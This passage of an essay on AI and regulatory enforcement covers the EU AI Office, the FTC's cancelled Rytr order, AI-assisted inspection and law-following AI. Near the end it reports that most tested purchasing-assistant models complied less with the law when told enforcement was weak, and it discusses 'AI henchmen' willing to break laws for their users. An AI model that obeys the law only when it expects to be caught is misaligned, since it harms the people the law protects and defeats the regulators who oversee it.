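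Judging the answers will be harder. The office's evaluation unit reportedly has 36 people, or about one for each company that received a request. The office can bring in outside scientists and demand access to a model's source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. But a company knows its own model far better than an evaluator does, and it may release a new one before the evaluator has finished assessing the old one.

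Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies replace their leading models so often that this exemption already matters less than it did.

National authorities are responsible for most other parts of the Act, and reports conflict on how many of the 27 member states have named theirs. Much of the confusion arises because the Act required several steps. By August 2025, each state had to name at least one authority to supervise products on the market and one to oversee the bodies that certify them, and to designate a single point of contact. A state that had done one of these things could appear on one list of compliant countries and not on another. Germany had chosen its telecoms regulator by the deadline but had not passed the law to appoint it. Italy named two agencies by law that September. A government can also name an authority without giving it staff,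 so even an agreed count would be a poor measure of enforcement capacity.

For now, these authorities have less to enforce than the EU first planned. The Act classifies hiring software as high-risk, but the EU has postponed the rules for such systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Although this is a delay rather than non-enforcement, it has much the same effect on applicants rejected by software in the meantime.

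AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, will make it harder to divide the work between regulators. Suppose a Portuguese start-up builds a purchasing agent on an American company's model, and the agent defrauds a supplier. The AI Office supervises the model and a Portuguese authority may supervise the agent, but each might need information the other holds. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) expect this split to slow regulators down and argue that governments are struggling to pay for the expertise needed to oversee agents.

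### The FTC and the review writer

American federal agencies have mostly applied older laws to AI. In April 2024 several of them declared in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) that existing law also covered automated systems. That September the FTC announced cases against five companies. Three involved deceptive business opportunities, and another concerned DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer".

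The fifth case was against Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the tool wrote detailed, genuine-sounding reviews with little input and no regard for accuracy, and that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of them. Rytr settled by agreeing to stop selling the review service. The commission approved the settlement in December 2024 over the dissents of two Republicans, including Ferguson.

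A year later Ferguson was chairman, and he and the only other remaining commissioner canceled the order against Rytr. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that a company that supplies a tool is liable for deception only in limited circumstances, such as when it has reason to know that a customer will use the tool to deceive. The complaint didn't allege that Rytr knew this, or even that anyone had published a false review. Ferguson argued that the complaint's reasoning would also make pencil and printer manufacturers liable.

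His legal objection is serious, because the complaint left out the step that connects the tool to a deceived customer. The comparison with pencils is weaker, because the tool, unlike a pencil, can make up the details of a meal the writer never ate. The order also relied on the White House's AI Action Plan, which told the FTC to review its past orders and set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the first order the FTC had set aside under the plan. The commissioners reasoned that any burden is undue if the company broke no law, so the decision doesn't show whether they would also set aside an order against a company that had broken the law.

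This decision came with published reasons that anyone can criticize, unlike a quiet decision to stop investigating. But nobody was likely to challenge it in court, because Rytr had agreed to it.

The FTC has warned companies to obey its 2024 rule against fake reviews. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes this as a shift in enforcement from the tool to the people who misuse it. This approach is fairer to honest users of the tool but costs more to enforce, because the agency has to find the people who post fake reviews. One order against a software company can stop thousands of those reviews.

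The agency says it will keep acting against companies that use AI to break the law or that deceive people about what their AI can do. The example it gave, the DoNotPay order, dates from three days before the inauguration, but the agency has brought cases since. In April 2025 it accused Workado of claiming 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text, when a test had found 53%. In August it sued Air AI over its promises to small businesses. These cases protect people who buy AI products but do little for people when an employer or lender uses AI to judge them.

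For those people, federal civil-rights law matters more. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, points out that the Civil Rights Act already requires any screening device to measure what the job needs (Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*). But her argument relies on disparate impact, which the EEOC has stopped pursuing. The Justice Department did obtain a $9,460 penalty in February 2026 from an IT company whose AI-written job advertisements sought only holders of certain visas. Anyone could read those advertisements, but a screening tool that gave American applicants lower scores would have left no such public evidence.

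### What AI could make cheaper

An inspector who spent half an hour on each of 391 employers' websites would need about 195 hours, or five weeks of work, to check them all once. An AI agent could check them every week and save a copy of each audit before the employer replaced it. It could also compare each audit with the law's requirements. When the city made this comparison it found one problem, while the Comptroller found 17. Agents can already browse websites and collect documents, so this would require little new capability.

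It wouldn't solve the problem of null compliance, however, because software can read only what an employer publishes. To find out whether an employer that publishes nothing uses a covered tool, an agency still needs the legal power to ask and must be willing to use that power.

Inspectors could get around some of this secrecy by testing the tools from outside. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies and found that applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back. That took a large research project, but a city agency might manage something similar if AI wrote the applications. Employers would object to the fake applicants and might use AI to screen them out.

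So far, there is more evidence that AI could help agencies than that it has. The estimate of what OSHA could gain by choosing its inspections with machine learning, for example, is based only on past data. New York City's department now has a Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations, but the division is too new to judge.

People with complaints may benefit sooner. An AI assistant could have told Rebecca Sheppard which documents to send to the credit bureaus and when her right to sue would expire, and it could have drafted the letters. Levine doesn't want a world in which every consumer needs an AI agent to counter a seller's algorithm, because he thinks individuals will lose. He is probably right where the company holds all the records. But a person who has the evidence, as Sheppard did, would be better off with such help.

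### Too many complaints and too few experts

AI tools can also overwhelm an agency by making complaints easier to produce. This has at least partly happened already, if the CFPB is right that AI tools helped cause its flood of credit-reporting complaints. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 genuine complaints a month and has time to read 500. If AI tools add 19,000 duplicates and fakes that look just as genuine, a random 500 will include only about 25 genuine complaints.

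The agency could use AI to sort the complaints, but a filter that discarded 5% of the genuine ones would turn away 50 people every month, and most would never know why. Levine has complained that companies hide behind technology to ignore their customers, and an overwhelmed agency could easily end up doing the same.

A lack of expertise also weakens enforcement. New York's department admitted that it didn't understand the tools it was supposed to regulate, and AI companies can pay specialists far more than a government can. AI might narrow this gap by explaining technical documents to inspectors who aren't engineers. But the best systems come from the companies that regulators need to check. If the AI Office used a company's model to help evaluate that same model, it would need an independent way to check that help.

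### Enforcement that needs fewer people

So far, AI has only extended work that agencies already do. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers a future in which AI agents outperform people at most tasks and take over much of the work of writing, interpreting and enforcing law. Kolt predicts that their enforcement abilities could both strengthen and undermine institutions built on the rule of law. At the extreme, a government might detect almost every violation.

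Near-perfect enforcement would make laws more severe without any legislature amending them, which would be a form of policy drift. If AI raised the chance of getting caught from one in ten to a certainty, the expected penalty for breaking a rule would rise tenfold. Legislators who wanted to keep the old balance would have to cut fines and repeal rules that people tolerate only because officials rarely apply them.

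Cheap enforcement would also weaken the best excuse for not enforcing the law, that no agency can pursue every violation. If examining one more lender cost almost nothing, an administration that left lenders alone could no longer blame a staff shortage. It would have to say that it didn't want the law enforced, and voters and courts could judge that more easily.

A government could still aim such a system at its opponents and spare its friends. Robert Jackson warned against choosing a person and then searching for an offense. That search used to take investigators weeks, but an AI agent with access to tax, property and employment records might do it in minutes. Officials have also needed other people to carry out such plans, and people can refuse or resign. After many lawyers left the Civil Rights Division in 2025, the administration had to look for replacements, which it might not need to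 do if it had capable AI agents.

No government is known to enforce all its laws this way, so this is a prediction. But it follows from the same worry as the argument about why states serve people at all. Inspectors matter partly because they can refuse to carry out an order. Replacing them with AI could therefore make a protection stronger in ordinary times but more dangerous under a government that wants to abuse it.

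### AI built to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when the person giving the orders wants them broken. They warn of "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and willing to break the law for them. They worry most about agents that work for governments, since these could replace officials who might have refused an illegal order.

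Kolt describes a start-up whose founder delegates market research, product design and the investor pitch to three AI agents. The first might collect data in breach of a website's terms, the second might copy a patented design and the third might exaggerate the company's prospects. No regulator could watch every such company. If the agents declined to do these things, most of the violations would not happen and nobody would have to detect them.

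That would make an unenforced law much more valuable, because AI systems would still follow it. A lender's AI that refused to discriminate would protect borrowers even if the CFPB never examined the lender, and would keep doing so after a change of president.

The evidence that developers can reliably build law-following agents is weak so far. Most of the models that Okamoto and colleagues tested as purchasing assistants complied less with the law once they were given information about how weak enforcement was, which a law-following agent is not supposed to do. The summer's hacking incidents also suggest that companies don't fully control their most advanced models.

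Even a perfectly obedient AI agent would have to decide what the law is. It might not know whether a hiring tool "substantially assists" a recruiter, which employers and auditors already disagree about. It might also have to choose between following the text of an old law, such as the Logan Act, and ignoring it as nearly everyone does. Kolt adds that AI agents may eventually help write the rules that govern them, in which case following the law would no longer guarantee that they obey people.

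Developers would also be tempted to sell agents that ask fewer questions, because some customers would prefer them. A legislature could require agents to follow the law, but that requirement would need enforcing like any other. Enforcing it would at least take less work, since a regulator could test a few dozen models before release instead of inspecting every company that uses them. In Europe, the AI Office, which has 36 evaluators, would probably do this work.
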